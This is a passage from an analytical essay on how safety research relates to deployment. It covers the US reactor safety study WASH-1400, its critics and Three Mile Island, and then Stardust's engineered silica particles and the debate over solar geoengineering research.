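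Two years later, experts reviewing large reactors planned for Illinois and New York realised that a melted core might break through the containment. They called this the China syndrome, after a joke about how far down the molten fuel would go. Some of the AEC's advisers wanted containment strong enough to withstand a melted core. General Electric, a reactor builder, proposed making the emergency cooling so reliable that the core would never melt.

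The AEC rejected General Electric's request to trade weaker containment for better cooling but moved a long way in that direction. Its 1965 draft design rules required containment to survive even if the emergency cooling failed completely. The 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin" and added many requirements for back-up equipment. The AEC also shifted research money from studies of how molten fuel behaves to tests of emergency cooling.

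These terms let large reactors go ahead without proof that a containment building could hold a melted core. The AEC issued 5 construction permits in 1966, 14 in 1967 and 23 in 1968. Companies had ordered most of those reactors before the new draft, so the change cannot have caused the orders, but a strict version of the 1965 rule might well have stopped many of them from being built. Better emergency cooling also made a melted core less likely, so some of the extra building came with a safety gain, but the AEC gave up protection in case the cooling failed. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote that the industry could no longer call a disaster impossible and had to argue that it was very improbable.

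Nobody could yet support that argument with numbers. In 1969 E. P. Epler, an adviser to the AEC, pointed out that most plants had events every year that required a quick shutdown, and estimated that the shutdown system would fail about once in a thousand attempts. With 1,000 reactors, one such failure could happen every year. General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, a figure that Stephen Hanauer, an AEC technical adviser, called nonsense.

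### A study meant to bury another

By 1971 the AEC needed a better answer to questions about reactor accidents. Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska had asked for the unpublished update, and the AEC had refused but promised him a new study. A federal court had ordered it to consider more hazards in its environmental statements. The new Environmental Protection Agency asked why those statements left out the worst accidents. In 1972, at public hearings on emergency cooling, opponents accused the AEC of silencing staff who disagreed with it.

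That March the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of a serious accident. Wellock uses the notebook of Tom Murley, an AEC staff member who helped Rasmussen, to show what officials expected. The AEC's general manager hoped the study would "bury WASH-740". Its chairman, James Schlesinger, expected to learn that existing designs were far more cautious than necessary. Commissioner James Ramey, a strong supporter of nuclear power, feared that any estimate of deaths would do harm, and said of the study, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it."

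Ramey gave way in May 1973, after a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups threatened to sue for the old update and the AEC decided it had to release it. Rasmussen, who had done little of the detailed analysis by then, also offered a rough estimate that the chance of an accident with serious health effects was one in a million. In September he told Congress that he expected his report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power, and the AEC began writing in its environmental statements that the study would deal with the worst accidents.

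The AEC was therefore using the study to answer critics almost a year before there was a draft. This may be the most direct way the study helped deployment, since licensing could continue while the work was under way. The AEC issued 14 construction permits in 1973 and 23 in 1974, though there is no evidence that it would have stopped without the promise of a study.

### From pumps and valves to a probability

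Rasmussen's method, probabilistic risk assessment, estimates the chance and consequences of accidents by combining the failure rates of a system's parts. It was useful because there had been no core melts to count in the kind of reactor he was studying, but engineers had records of how often pumps, valves and power supplies failed.

A fault tree begins with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backwards to its possible causes. Suppose the cooling system has two pumps, each with a 1% chance of failing when needed, and either pump is enough. If they fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. Both pumps also depend on one power supply, which has a 0.1% chance of failing. The system fails if both pumps fail or the power supply fails, so the total chance is about 0.11%.

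An event tree works forwards from the start of an accident. In an example where a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years and the containment has a 10% chance of failing after the core melts, the pipe break can end in three ways: the core does not melt, the core melts but the containment holds, or the core melts and the containment fails.

| Emergency cooling | Containment | Result | Chance per reactor-year |
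|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Core stays intact | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Fails | Holds | Core melts, small release | About 1 in 1 million |
| Fails | Fails | Core melts, large release | About 1 in 9 million |

Analysts repeat this for every kind of accident they can think of and add up the results. The numbers here are made up to show how an estimate can go wrong. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance that a maintenance worker leaves valves closed on both pumps. The chance of losing the cooling rises from 0.0011 to about 0.0061, and a core melt becomes more than five times as likely, although neither pump is any less reliable. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a single cause a common-cause failure. An analyst who overlooks it will think that a second pump makes the plant much safer than it does.

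### What Rasmussen's team found

About 60 people worked on the study, WASH-1400, which cost about $4 million. The August 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000 per reactor-year, almost 60 times the one in a million that officials had expected. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over safety regulation when Congress broke up the AEC, published the final version, *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975. That version put the chance at one in 20,000. The study also found that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures mattered more than the sudden break of a very large pipe, which engineers had concentrated on.

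The difference mattered because people expected so many reactors. With 1,000 reactors, a one-in-a-million annual chance of a core melt at each would mean one melt every 1,000 years on average, while a chance of one in 17,000 would mean one every 17 years. The summary of the final report rejected this calculation for the year 2000, arguing that later reactors would be safer, as later cars and aircraft had been. The United States had 104 reactors in 2000.

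The study's findings about consequences were more reassuring. Rasmussen's team calculated that most core melts would kill nobody, because the containment would hold the radioactive material long enough for much of it to settle. The worst accident they reported would cause 3,300 early deaths, with a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year. The summary compared the risk from 100 operating reactors with other dangers. An American's chance of dying in a reactor accident was one in 5 billion a year, compared with one in 4,000 for car accidents, and a reactor accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite strike that killed the same number.

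These comparisons counted only people who would die soon after the accident. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance, the study's figures imply fewer than ten early deaths. A separate table gives 170 extra cancers a year over a few decades for an accident of the same likelihood, or about 5,000 potentially fatal cancers over 30 years. For the worst case, *All About Meltdowns*, published by CCNR, a Canadian group critical of nuclear power, cites the study's figure of 45,000 fatal cancers in addition to the 3,300 early deaths. The graphs that compared reactors with air crashes and earthquakes therefore left out more than 90% of the deaths in the worst case.

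### Criticism, withdrawal and Three Mile Island

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the study, which the federal government was using as proof that reactors were safe. That year Morris Udall, the chairman of a House committee, complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC asked a group of seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it.

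Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. But they could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, and they were certain that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty. They found that the team had too little data, made some statistical errors and did not deal adequately with common-cause failures. But the team had also given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, which pushed its estimate upward. They also found that the summary described the report poorly and had encouraged people to misuse it.

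Supporters of the industry could accept much of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* agreed that the study's range of uncertainty was too narrow by a factor of 13, but judged that the study had most likely overstated the risk by a factor of 12.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and told its staff not to use the absolute risk figures uncritically. Murley later recalled "a chilling effect on the staff", as quoted in *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short NRC history also by Wellock.

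Two months later, on 28 March, pumps stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and a maintenance error kept the back-up pumps from working. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped. The operators misread what was happening and shut down pumps they needed, and part of the core melted. The containment held in most of the radioactive material.

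Rasmussen's team had studied a different design and had not predicted this exact sequence. But they had identified small leaks and operator error as major dangers, and had predicted that containment would usually prevent a disaster. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not reflect these findings. The official inquiries after the accident called for more risk assessment, and the NRC resumed using it.

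One accident can help to choose between two estimates of risk, though it cannot confirm that the risk is one in 20,000. By the end of 1978, US power reactors had operated for roughly 540 reactor-years. The chance of at least one core melt in that time was 2.7% if the annual chance per reactor was one in 20,000, but only 0.05% if it was one in a million. The accident was therefore about 50 times more likely under Rasmussen's finding than under the belief he had set out to confirm.

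The overconfident summary may have made reactors somewhat less safe, as well as damaging the study's credibility. The AEC had wanted a study that would reassure the public, and the dispute over that reassurance made it harder for regulators to act on the study's findings.

### Orders and public opinion

Reactor orders collapsed after the draft of WASH-1400 came out in August 1974, which suggests that the study did not make companies or the public much keener on reactors.

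| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 | Rasmussen's study begins |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | Oil embargo begins |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | Draft of WASH-1400 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | Final version |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | Lewis review |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | Partial withdrawal, then Three Mile Island |
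| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 | |

American utilities and government agencies ordered 259 reactors between 1953 and 2003, 218 of them before 1974 and only 13 after that year. The boom came while the best-known official study was still WASH-740, which estimated that a major accident could kill 3,400 people. The boom ended more than four years before Three Mile Island, so neither reassuring studies nor the accident explains the main rise and fall in orders.

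The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), written for Congress, attributes the industry's decline to slower growth in electricity demand, high construction costs, operating problems, stricter regulation and public opposition. Companies had committed to large reactors before anyone had finished building one. In Washington state, builders spent $2.1 billion on a plant and stopped work when it was 60% complete. A convincing estimate of accident risk would not have made such a plant affordable. Some safety work raised costs, because regulators required expensive changes to reactors already built or designed.

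The study might still have helped to save reactors that companies had already ordered. The AEC and NRC issued 46 construction permits from 1975 to 1978, and 68 of the 132 reactors that ever received full-power licences got them after 1974. In 1976 voters in seven states considered measures to restrict new reactors and rejected them all. While states and local governments were debating such limits, Rasmussen defended the technology in his article *Nuclear power*, arguing that no reactor accident had killed or injured a member of the public. He may have swayed some voters, but the results don't show how many, and jobs and electricity prices gave people other reasons to reject the measures.

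Polls do not suggest that the study reassured the public. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen* cites a 1976 survey in which 48% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants and 31% opposed it. According to Resources' *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, supporters had once outnumbered opponents by three to one, but by only two to one in October 1978. Most people still supported nuclear power six months after the Three Mile Island accident. Opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s. The sociologist Eugene Rosa, quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support*, links this largely to the nuclear weapons build-up in Europe.

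The gap between belief in safety and support for nuclear power was even clearer in a later poll. In 1999, 60% of Americans thought nuclear plants had become safer, but only 45% supported using them, down 10 percentage points from 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says*. Half thought a serious accident was likely, the same share as in 1989.

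### More power from the same reactors

After Three Mile Island, the NRC and the industry used risk assessment mainly to find weaknesses. In 1988, for example, the NRC required plants to prepare for a complete loss of mains and back-up power, a danger that Rasmussen's team had identified 13 years earlier. Researchers extended the method to fires, floods and earthquakes. In 1990 the NRC published a new study of five plants, based on 15 more years of data, and found them safer than WASH-1400 had estimated.

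Risk assessment can also show that a rule is stricter than it needs to be. Saul Levine, who had managed Rasmussen's study day to day, found both kinds of rule when he compared the study with the regulations of 1975. In 1998 the NRC issued guidance that lets a plant's owner use risk estimates to request changes to the plant's licence. The agency will normally consider a change that raises the chance of core damage by up to one in 100,000 a year, as long as the plant's total stays below about one in 10,000 a year. An owner can therefore undo part of a safety gain, for example by testing some equipment less often, but the limit prevents a large safety gain from leading to a higher risk than before, which can happen in Trammell's model.

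Existing reactors also became much more productive. They generated 56% of what they could have produced by running at full power all year in 1980, and 90% in 2002. The number of reactors in the United States stayed at 104 from 1998 to 2003, but their output rose by 13%, nearly all of it because they ran more of the time. Some reactors also got permission to run at higher power, and the country's total nuclear capacity rose by nearly 2%. Better management and training must explain much of the improvement, but risk assessment also helped, for example by showing operators which equipment they could safely repair without shutting down the reactor.

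This growth added little danger. Most of the risk comes from having a reactor in service, so running it for 90% of the year instead of 56% raises the risk by less than it raises electricity output. But operating at higher power leaves more radioactive material in the core, which would make an accident somewhat worse.

A longer licence adds risk because it adds years of operation. In 2000 the NRC began extending licences from 40 years to 60. A plant that runs for 60 years has the same total risk as one that runs for 40 only if its average risk per year is a third lower. The NRC bases its decision mainly on whether the owner can manage ageing equipment, so risk assessment is not the main reason for these extensions. Risk assessment is part of the environmental review, though, and in 2015 WASH-1400 was an exhibit in hearings about the Indian Point plant near New York City.

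### Smaller emergency zones and the new rules

Risk research at first enlarged the area around a reactor that needs emergency plans. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required detailed plans for everyone within about 10 miles of a plant, a distance that officials had based partly on the accidents modeled in WASH-1400. A 2023 rule lets developers of small reactors and other new designs use a smaller zone if they show radiation doses outside it would stay low. For some designs, the zone might end at the plant's fence.

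Smaller emergency planning zones could open up sites near towns and old coal plants, so they are a much clearer case of safety research leading to deployment than WASH-1400 was. A zone with a one-mile radius covers 1% of the area of a ten-mile zone. If the new designs are as safe as their developers calculate, residents lose little protection. But those calculations depend on fault trees for reactors with almost no operating record, a weakness the 1974 estimates shared. If an analyst has missed a common-cause failure, people outside the site boundary will have no detailed evacuation plan.

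In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. He also told the agency to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk. A second order let the Department of Energy approve test reactors without an NRC licence, and set a target of having three running by 4 July 2026. Trump's goal was to increase US nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050.

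The first order argued that the NRC had paid too much attention to remote risks and too little to the costs of avoiding them. The engineer Chauncey Starr made a similar argument in 1969, complaining of "nuclear hypochondriacs" and proposing to compare reactors with other accepted dangers. Decades of risk assessment have given this argument better support than Starr had. But the wish for more electricity came first, and a deadline for approving reactors does not make them safer. If capacity quadruples, the risk per gigawatt must fall by three-quarters to keep total risk the same.

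### Deaths from accidents and deaths from coal

The harm from building more reactors also depends on what would otherwise have produced the electricity. In 1984 the US Office of Technology Assessment judged that the country could meet any plausible growth in demand entirely with coal. It mentioned acid rain and climate change as drawbacks, but coal smoke also kills people every year during normal operation. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that air pollution from European coal plants caused about 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour (a billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity, with a plausible range of about 6 to 98.

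The average US reactor generated 7.3 terawatt-hours in 2003. Generating that much electricity from coal would have killed about 180 people at the European death rate for coal power. Reactor accidents would kill an average of 2.4 people per reactor-year, on the pessimistic assumption that a core melts once in 20,000 reactor-years and every melt is as bad as the worst case in WASH-1400, with 3,300 early deaths and 45,000 fatal cancers.

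The uncertainty that Lewis and colleagues criticised does not change this comparison much. For reactor accidents to kill as many people as coal, a worst-case melt would have to happen about once every 270 reactor-years, or every two and a half years with 104 reactors. Even at the low end of the range for coal, the rate would have to be about one every 1,100 reactor-years. US reactors had completed about 3,000 reactor-years by the end of 2003. Three Mile Island was the only core melt in a large American plant by then, and it released little radiation.

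Accidents can also cause harm other than deaths. Rasmussen's team thought that the largest accident might force people to leave 290 square miles of land and cause $14 billion of damage. The comparison also depends on reactors replacing coal. Markandya and Wilkinson put deaths from gas at about 2.8 per terawatt-hour, or about 20 a year for the output of one reactor. A reactor that replaces wind power or unneeded electricity prevents hardly any deaths from pollution.

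WASH-1400 did little to prevent deaths from coal, since reactor orders collapsed after it appeared. The later rise in output is a better example of safety work and wider use together reducing harm. Between 1998 and 2003, the same 104 reactors increased their yearly output by 90 terawatt-hours. If all of that replaced coal power, it prevented about 2,200 deaths a year at the European death rate, or about 550 at the low end of the range.

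## Research on less harmful aerosols for solar geoengineering

Companies were already building reactors when researchers studied their safety, but no government has yet used aerosols to cool the Earth. There are therefore no orders or output figures to show whether safer particles led to more use. The evidence comes from laboratory results, business plans and disputes over small experiments. The question has become more pressing because a company with $75 million from investors has designed a particle that it hopes governments will buy.

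### What sulphate does besides cooling the Earth

Most research on stratospheric aerosol injection assumes that aircraft would imitate volcanoes by releasing sulphur dioxide. A large eruption can put millions of tonnes of the gas into the stratosphere. *Stratospheric aerosol injection can weaken the carbon dioxide greenhouse effect* explains that the gas then turns into fine sulphate particles, which cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines temporarily lowered global temperatures. Sulphate gradually falls out of the stratosphere, so aircraft would have to keep replacing it to maintain the cooling.

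Sulphate also absorbs infrared radiation, the heat the Earth gives off. This warms the stratosphere, which could disturb atmospheric circulation and change rainfall.

The damage to ozone comes from chlorine, much of it from chemicals in refrigerants and spray cans that countries have since banned. Most of this chlorine is in two compounds that do not attack ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. The two can react with each other on the surface of a particle and release chlorine gas. Sunlight splits the gas into atoms, and each atom can destroy many ozone molecules because it is released again after each round of reactions. Nitrogen dioxide normally helps return chlorine to an inactive form, but sulphate particles convert some of the reactive nitrogen into other compounds, so more chlorine stays active.

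Spector, Kislev and colleagues (2026), in *Composite sub-micron solid particles*, point out that the same properties of sulphate determine how much sunlight it reflects, how much surface it offers for reactions and how much infrared it absorbs, so nobody can adjust these effects separately. With a solid particle, engineers could choose the core material for its effect on light and heat, and treat the surface to make it less reactive.

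### From calcite to silica

In 2016 the Harvard physicist David Keith and colleagues proposed using calcite, the main mineral in limestone, as the aerosol. Calcite is alkaline, so it might react with hydrogen chloride and carry the chlorine out of the stratosphere as it fell. They estimated from a model that calcite could cool the Earth while increasing ozone. A 2018 review, *Evaluating climate geoengineering proposals in the context of the Paris Agreement*, described calcite as non-toxic and unlikely to heat the stratosphere much, but warned that little was known about its chemistry there.

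Later experiments made the ozone benefit much less certain. *Unanticipated Side Effects of Stratospheric Albedo Modification Proposals* (2019) reported that calcite reacts with acids in the stratosphere to form a more complicated mixture, parts of which can lead to ozone loss. The particles might also help ice clouds form over the poles. After falling lower, they might change high clouds elsewhere.

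In *Uptake of stratospheric species on minerals proposed for stratospheric aerosol injection*, Lostier, Segev and colleagues (2026) measured how much hydrogen chloride sticks to calcite, alumina and two forms of silica. At stratospheric concentrations, less than 20% of the hydrogen chloride that calcite takes up may react with it. The rest stays on the surface, where it could react with chlorine nitrate and release chlorine. Calcite held about 3,400 times as much hydrogen chloride as amorphous (non-crystalline) silica.

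They used these measurements to roughly estimate ozone loss. An earlier modelling study had found that releasing 5 million tonnes of alumina a year could destroy 1% to 10% of the ozone layer. In that model, ozone loss was roughly proportional to how readily chlorine nitrate reacted on the surface. Lostier and colleagues assumed that this reactivity depends only on how much hydrogen chloride the surface holds. Alumina held about half as much as calcite and 1,600 times as much as amorphous silica. By this reasoning, calcite would destroy several per cent of the ozone layer or more, and amorphous silica far less than 0.1%. The ozone layer naturally varies by about 1% from year to year.

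Half of the research team worked for Stardust, the company developing a silica particle. The team took its measurements at room temperature on a commercial powder, and it acknowledges that a coating of sulphuric acid or competition from nitric acid could change the results. Silica also reflects less light than alumina, so the same cooling would require more silica.

Silica looks better than calcite for ozone, but it absorbs infrared, which would heat the stratosphere. Lederer, Wygoda and colleagues (2026), in *Solid-particle stratospheric aerosol injection*, calculate that calcite would cause only about a tenth as much heating.

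The 2016 model suggested that calcite could restore ozone, but within ten years, later research suggested that it might deplete ozone more than alumina would. A government that had started using calcite because of the 2016 model would have overestimated how much safer it was, which is the most damaging mistake in Trammell's model. The later research made calcite look less safe, so safety research does not always lower barriers to deployment.

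### The SCoPEx balloon experiment

Keith's group at Harvard also wanted to test particles in the stratosphere. Dykema, Keith and colleagues (2014), in *Stratospheric controlled perturbation experiment*, proposed a small balloon experiment, SCoPEx, to investigate the risks of solar geoengineering, including chemical reactions that laboratory work and models might miss. The balloon would release a few kilograms of material such as calcite and measure how the surrounding air changed. Talati, who served on the project's advisory committee, writes in *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (2025) that an ordinary plane flight releases more than that.

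In 2021 the team planned a flight in Sweden to check the equipment, without running the experiment. Leaders of the Sámi, an Indigenous people of the region, strongly opposed it, as did Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth. The researchers called off the flight after the committee advised them to. They considered moving the project to the United States, but Harvard cancelled it in March 2024.

Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker, who support such research, say in *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* (2021) that nobody thought SCoPEx posed a risk to the environment. Opponents feared that even a safe experiment would be a first step towards deployment and would distract governments from cutting emissions, so improving the balloon or its particles could not have met their objections.

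In a 2025 letter, the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann raised a similar worry about British plans for outdoor trials. They warned that small trials could develop a technology that someone else, such as Trump or Putin, might use on a large scale. O'Loughlin and Visioni quote the letter in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?* and reply that some trials mainly help to correct climate models. They distinguish these experiments from feasibility tests, such as finding out how high a plane can fly, which help people plan a deployment. By that distinction, SCoPEx was an experiment, so the warning applies less to it than to work on aircraft and spraying equipment.

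Opposition has not stopped research elsewhere. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding 22 projects, including five small outdoor experiments, overseen by an independent committee. Talati, who also sits on that committee, warns that if researchers cannot work openly, companies or armed forces will do the work in private. Three Israeli physicists founded Stardust a year before the Harvard cancellation, so the cancellation cannot have led to its founding. But it removed a public test of solid particles that could have been used to check the company's claims.

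### What Stardust has made and what it has shown

Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reports that most of Stardust's money came from a $60 million round in October 2025 led by the climate investment firm Lowercarbon Capital. Stardust wants to sell its technology to governments and has hired a Washington lobbying firm while it seeks regulation and possible US government contracts.

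Stardust kept its particle secret until 14 May 2026, when it released seven papers. It plans to use spheres of amorphous silica, half a micrometre across, with a water-repellent coating. Spector and colleagues, who work for the company, estimate that the spheres would stay in the stratosphere for about a year. A fleet of roughly 500 aircraft could spread 10 million tonnes a year, enough to reflect about 1% of sunlight and offset roughly two-thirds of the extra heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide.

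Stardust expects to make the particles for about $5 a kilogram, according to the abstracts reprinted in *Stardust has disclosed details of the materials* (Geoengineering News, 2026). At that price, 10 million tonnes a year would cost $50 billion, not including the flights. The company thinks it could build a plant producing 250,000 tonnes a year within about five years, and reach a million tonnes a year two years later.

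The safety case starts with the material, amorphous silica, which is already in food, toothpaste and drinking water and forms the skeletons of many sea creatures. Spector and colleagues estimate that releasing 10 million tonnes a year would add an average of 0.3 micrograms of silica to each cubic metre of air near the ground. That is about a hundredth of the fine-particle pollution people breathe now, and less than a thousandth of the highest concentration that caused no harm in inhalation studies. The estimate is a global average, so it does not show how much people in particular places would breathe.

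In laboratory tests, the coating survived ozone, acid fumes and as much ultraviolet light as it would receive in about 54 weeks in the lower stratosphere. It also stops the particles from clumping. In a spraying test, 50% to 85% of the coated powder by mass came out as particles smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre, compared with 10% of the uncoated powder. The coating is therefore a safety fix that also makes the product work better, like the more reliable aircraft engines that were cheaper to run.

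Independent scientists disagree about this evidence. One referee of Lederer and colleagues' modelling paper rated its scientific merit as high and asked for minor revisions. Another recommended rejecting it, partly because the model left out important effects and partly because Stardust had not shown that its particles would stay unreactive. That referee expected a silica shell to wear away in the stratosphere and expose any calcite inside. The referee also admitted to moral objections to Stardust, but the company can answer the point about the shell with data. Laboratory tests support the company's claim that the particles stay unreactive, but they cannot fully reproduce a year in the stratosphere.

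The same referee warned that breathing silica can cause silicosis, a deadly lung disease. But silicosis comes from crystalline silica, and Stardust's silica is amorphous. Geekspin's *A startup plans to cool Earth by blocking the sun* reports that the World Health Organization's cancer agency knows of no health risk from amorphous silica at low doses.

SilverLining's *Engineering a Particle for the Stratosphere* covers Stardust's study of the coated silica as part of a series on peer-reviewed research, so the company's chemistry has had some outside review. In June 2026 Stardust was still preparing papers on how to monitor the particles and how the climate would respond to them. Without those papers, outsiders can judge the particle better than they can judge the whole system.

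### Whether the business depends on safety

According to E&E News' *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*, Stardust's chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, has said that governments would consider the technology only if the company proved it "safe, practical, and controllable". By this account, the company cannot sell its product unless customers believe it is safe. Spector and colleagues describe choosing materials for their safety first and then checking whether they would work.

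A safer particle also gives Stardust something it can own. Anyone can buy sulphur dioxide, but Stardust wants to patent its particle, according to Meyer (2025), in *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million*. A company can do business without a safer particle, as Make Sunsets does by sending up balloons of sulphur dioxide and selling "Cooling Credits". But Make Sunsets' customers buy small releases, while Stardust needs governments to accept a very large programme.

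Solid particles could also make testing easier. The stratosphere already holds hundreds of thousands of tonnes of natural sulphate, so scientists would struggle to detect a small release. Silica is almost absent there, and Stardust plans to add trace elements that would identify its particles. On 3 December 2026, several people who had worked on the company's papers argued in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (Kushnir, 2026) that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools that any decision would require. Better measurement would help a government to reject the technology as well as to use it.

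No regulator has set a safety standard for aerosols, as the FAA did for twin-engine planes, so Stardust wrote its own. E&E News' *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules* describes the 14-page paper. A company that sets the standard for its own product has a reason to choose one it can meet. In SRM360's *Stardust Publishes New Details on Its Climate Cooling Plans*, the stratospheric physicist Marianna Linz called many of the requirements reasonable but some of the thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". Talati objected that nobody outside Stardust was checking whether it kept to its principles.

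One of those standards limits how much the particles may heat the stratosphere. Silica absorbs infrared, so the first particle could not reflect the full 1% of sunlight without exceeding this limit. Stardust is therefore developing a second particle, with a calcite core to reduce heating and a silica shell to reduce reactions. Spector and colleagues say this particle could reflect more than 1% within the same limit. The company thus plans to use part of a safety gain to produce more cooling, much as the developer in Trammell's model uses safety work to increase capability.

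Stardust says it is doing research and development and will not deploy anything until governments authorize it, and it has called deployment premature in one of its papers. But Geekspin, citing Politico Magazine, reports that the company told investors full-scale deployment could begin as early as 2035, when it expected to earn about $1.5 billion a year. Its manufacturing plan would reach only a million tonnes a year by about 2033, a tenth of what it would need to reflect 1% of sunlight. The date may be unrealistic, but it shows that Stardust offered investors a return that depends on deployment.

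### The argument that research leads to use

Critics of solar geoengineering often describe research as a slippery slope. Callies (2019), in *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, reduces the argument to two premises: research on aerosol injection will lead to deployment, and there are moral reasons not to deploy it. The conclusion is that nobody should do the research. This follows only if the moral reasons are decisive, because otherwise there may be stronger reasons to deploy. Callies doubts both premises in the version with decisive reasons.

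Callies notes that only about one in nine drug compounds gets from research to development. Even a finished technology may go unused, as when South Africa built a nuclear bomb and then dismantled its programme. On the moral premise, he thinks there are decisive reasons against using aerosols now, but that nobody can say whether this will always be true, and finding out may take more research.

The drug comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because drug companies test many compounds and need only one to work. If nine candidates each had an independent one-in-nine chance of success, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time. Researchers have already considered calcite, alumina, silica, titanium dioxide and synthetic diamond as aerosols, so the failure of one particle is weak evidence that the whole search will fail. Drugs also have regulators that can refuse approval. Callies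 wants similar oversight for geoengineering, with permission required at each step from the laboratory to a small deployment. He also suggests a separate team to look for faults and a formal role for the public.

*The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research* (Tang, 2023) identifies five ways research could lead to use. Research can make a technology cheaper and leave people unwilling to write off what they have spent. It can also make the idea seem normal, give more power to people who want deployment, create hype, or advance development in small steps. Tang does not think any of these is certain, but argues that the future is too uncertain to rule them out.

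SCoPEx shows little sign of anything on Tang's list. Harvard abandoned the project after ten years, despite the money and effort already spent, and the public dispute probably made such experiments harder to run. Stardust fits the list better. Its investors have money at stake, its lobbyists seek influence over policy, and its engineers are working on cheaper manufacturing and better spraying. Talati complained in 2025 that the company made strong claims about its particles before publishing any evidence, which can create hype.

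There are also signs that the idea is becoming more normal. Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that researchers, advocates and funders met privately in Iceland in November 2026 to discuss geoengineering. But a meeting of people already interested in the subject is weak evidence about governments or the public. In the survey experiments, a single news report about a field trial barely changed support.

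In *Solar geoengineering for profit*, Bruggink, Low and colleagues ask why supporters of research were surprised when a company like Stardust appeared. They draw on discussions among campaigners for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. Public research gave Stardust much to build on, including years of work on solid particles. But a company can grow out of a field without making deployment likely, since that would require a government to become a customer.

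Andow (2023) argues in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments* that Callies asks critics to prove too much. Critics need only show a credible threat that research will gain so much momentum that decision-makers pay too little attention to good reasons against deployment. If the threat is credible, governments should take precautions, which might mean strict regulation or having no large research programme without it. Andow does not claim that the threat is credible in every case. He criticizes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, for reporting how far experts agree that research will lead to deployment instead of assessing whether the threat is credible.

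On this account, the most useful evidence is how people respond to bad news. The Arctic Ice Project, which studied spreading tiny glass spheres over sea ice, ended its research amid concerns about the environment and deployment. When calcite proved more reactive than people had hoped, Stardust put it inside a silica shell. That was a sensible response to a safety problem, but the company still aimed to deploy. A problem that no new particle could solve would be a harder test, because the company would then have to give up its main product.

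Precaution can also count in favour of research. Bodansky and Parker fear that governments facing a climate emergency might use aerosols that nobody has tested properly. If that threat is also credible, a rule to avoid credible threats is not enough to decide whether to ban the research. However, experiments that could reveal a serious fault would help a government avoid a reckless decision, while building a factory or a fleet would do more to create momentum towards deployment.

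Bodansky and Parker also argue that the record of the 2010s counts against the slippery slope. Their main example is ocean iron fertilization, adding iron to the sea so that algae grow and absorb carbon dioxide. Opponents predicted that field research would lead to use. Instead, more than a dozen experiments raised doubts about its effectiveness and concerns about side effects, and governments lost interest. The UK funded three solar geoengineering projects after a major report in 2009, but did not renew them when they ended in 2014. The country's emissions fell by more than 30% from 2009 to 2021.

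Iron fertilization shows that research can discourage use when the results are bad, but as Bodansky and Parker acknowledge, it cannot show what happens when the results are good. The British example is also less convincing now that ARIA's programme is worth £56.8 million. The return of funding shows that a pause of several years can be temporary, though it does not prove that research leads to deployment.

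### Risks that a better particle leaves in place

If Stardust's claims are correct, its particles would avoid most of the ozone loss that sulphate causes, but several other dangers would remain because they come from the cooling itself or from the politics around it.

| Risk | What a better particle could change |
|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Could remove most of it, if the surface stays unreactive |
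| Heating of the stratosphere | Could remove most of it with a calcite core, but less with plain silica |
| Unequal effects on different regions | Could reduce only the part that heating causes |
| Rapid warming if injection stops | Almost nothing |
| Conflict over who decides | Little, though tagged particles could show who released them |
| Unknown side effects | Might increase them, since volcanoes have tested only sulphate |

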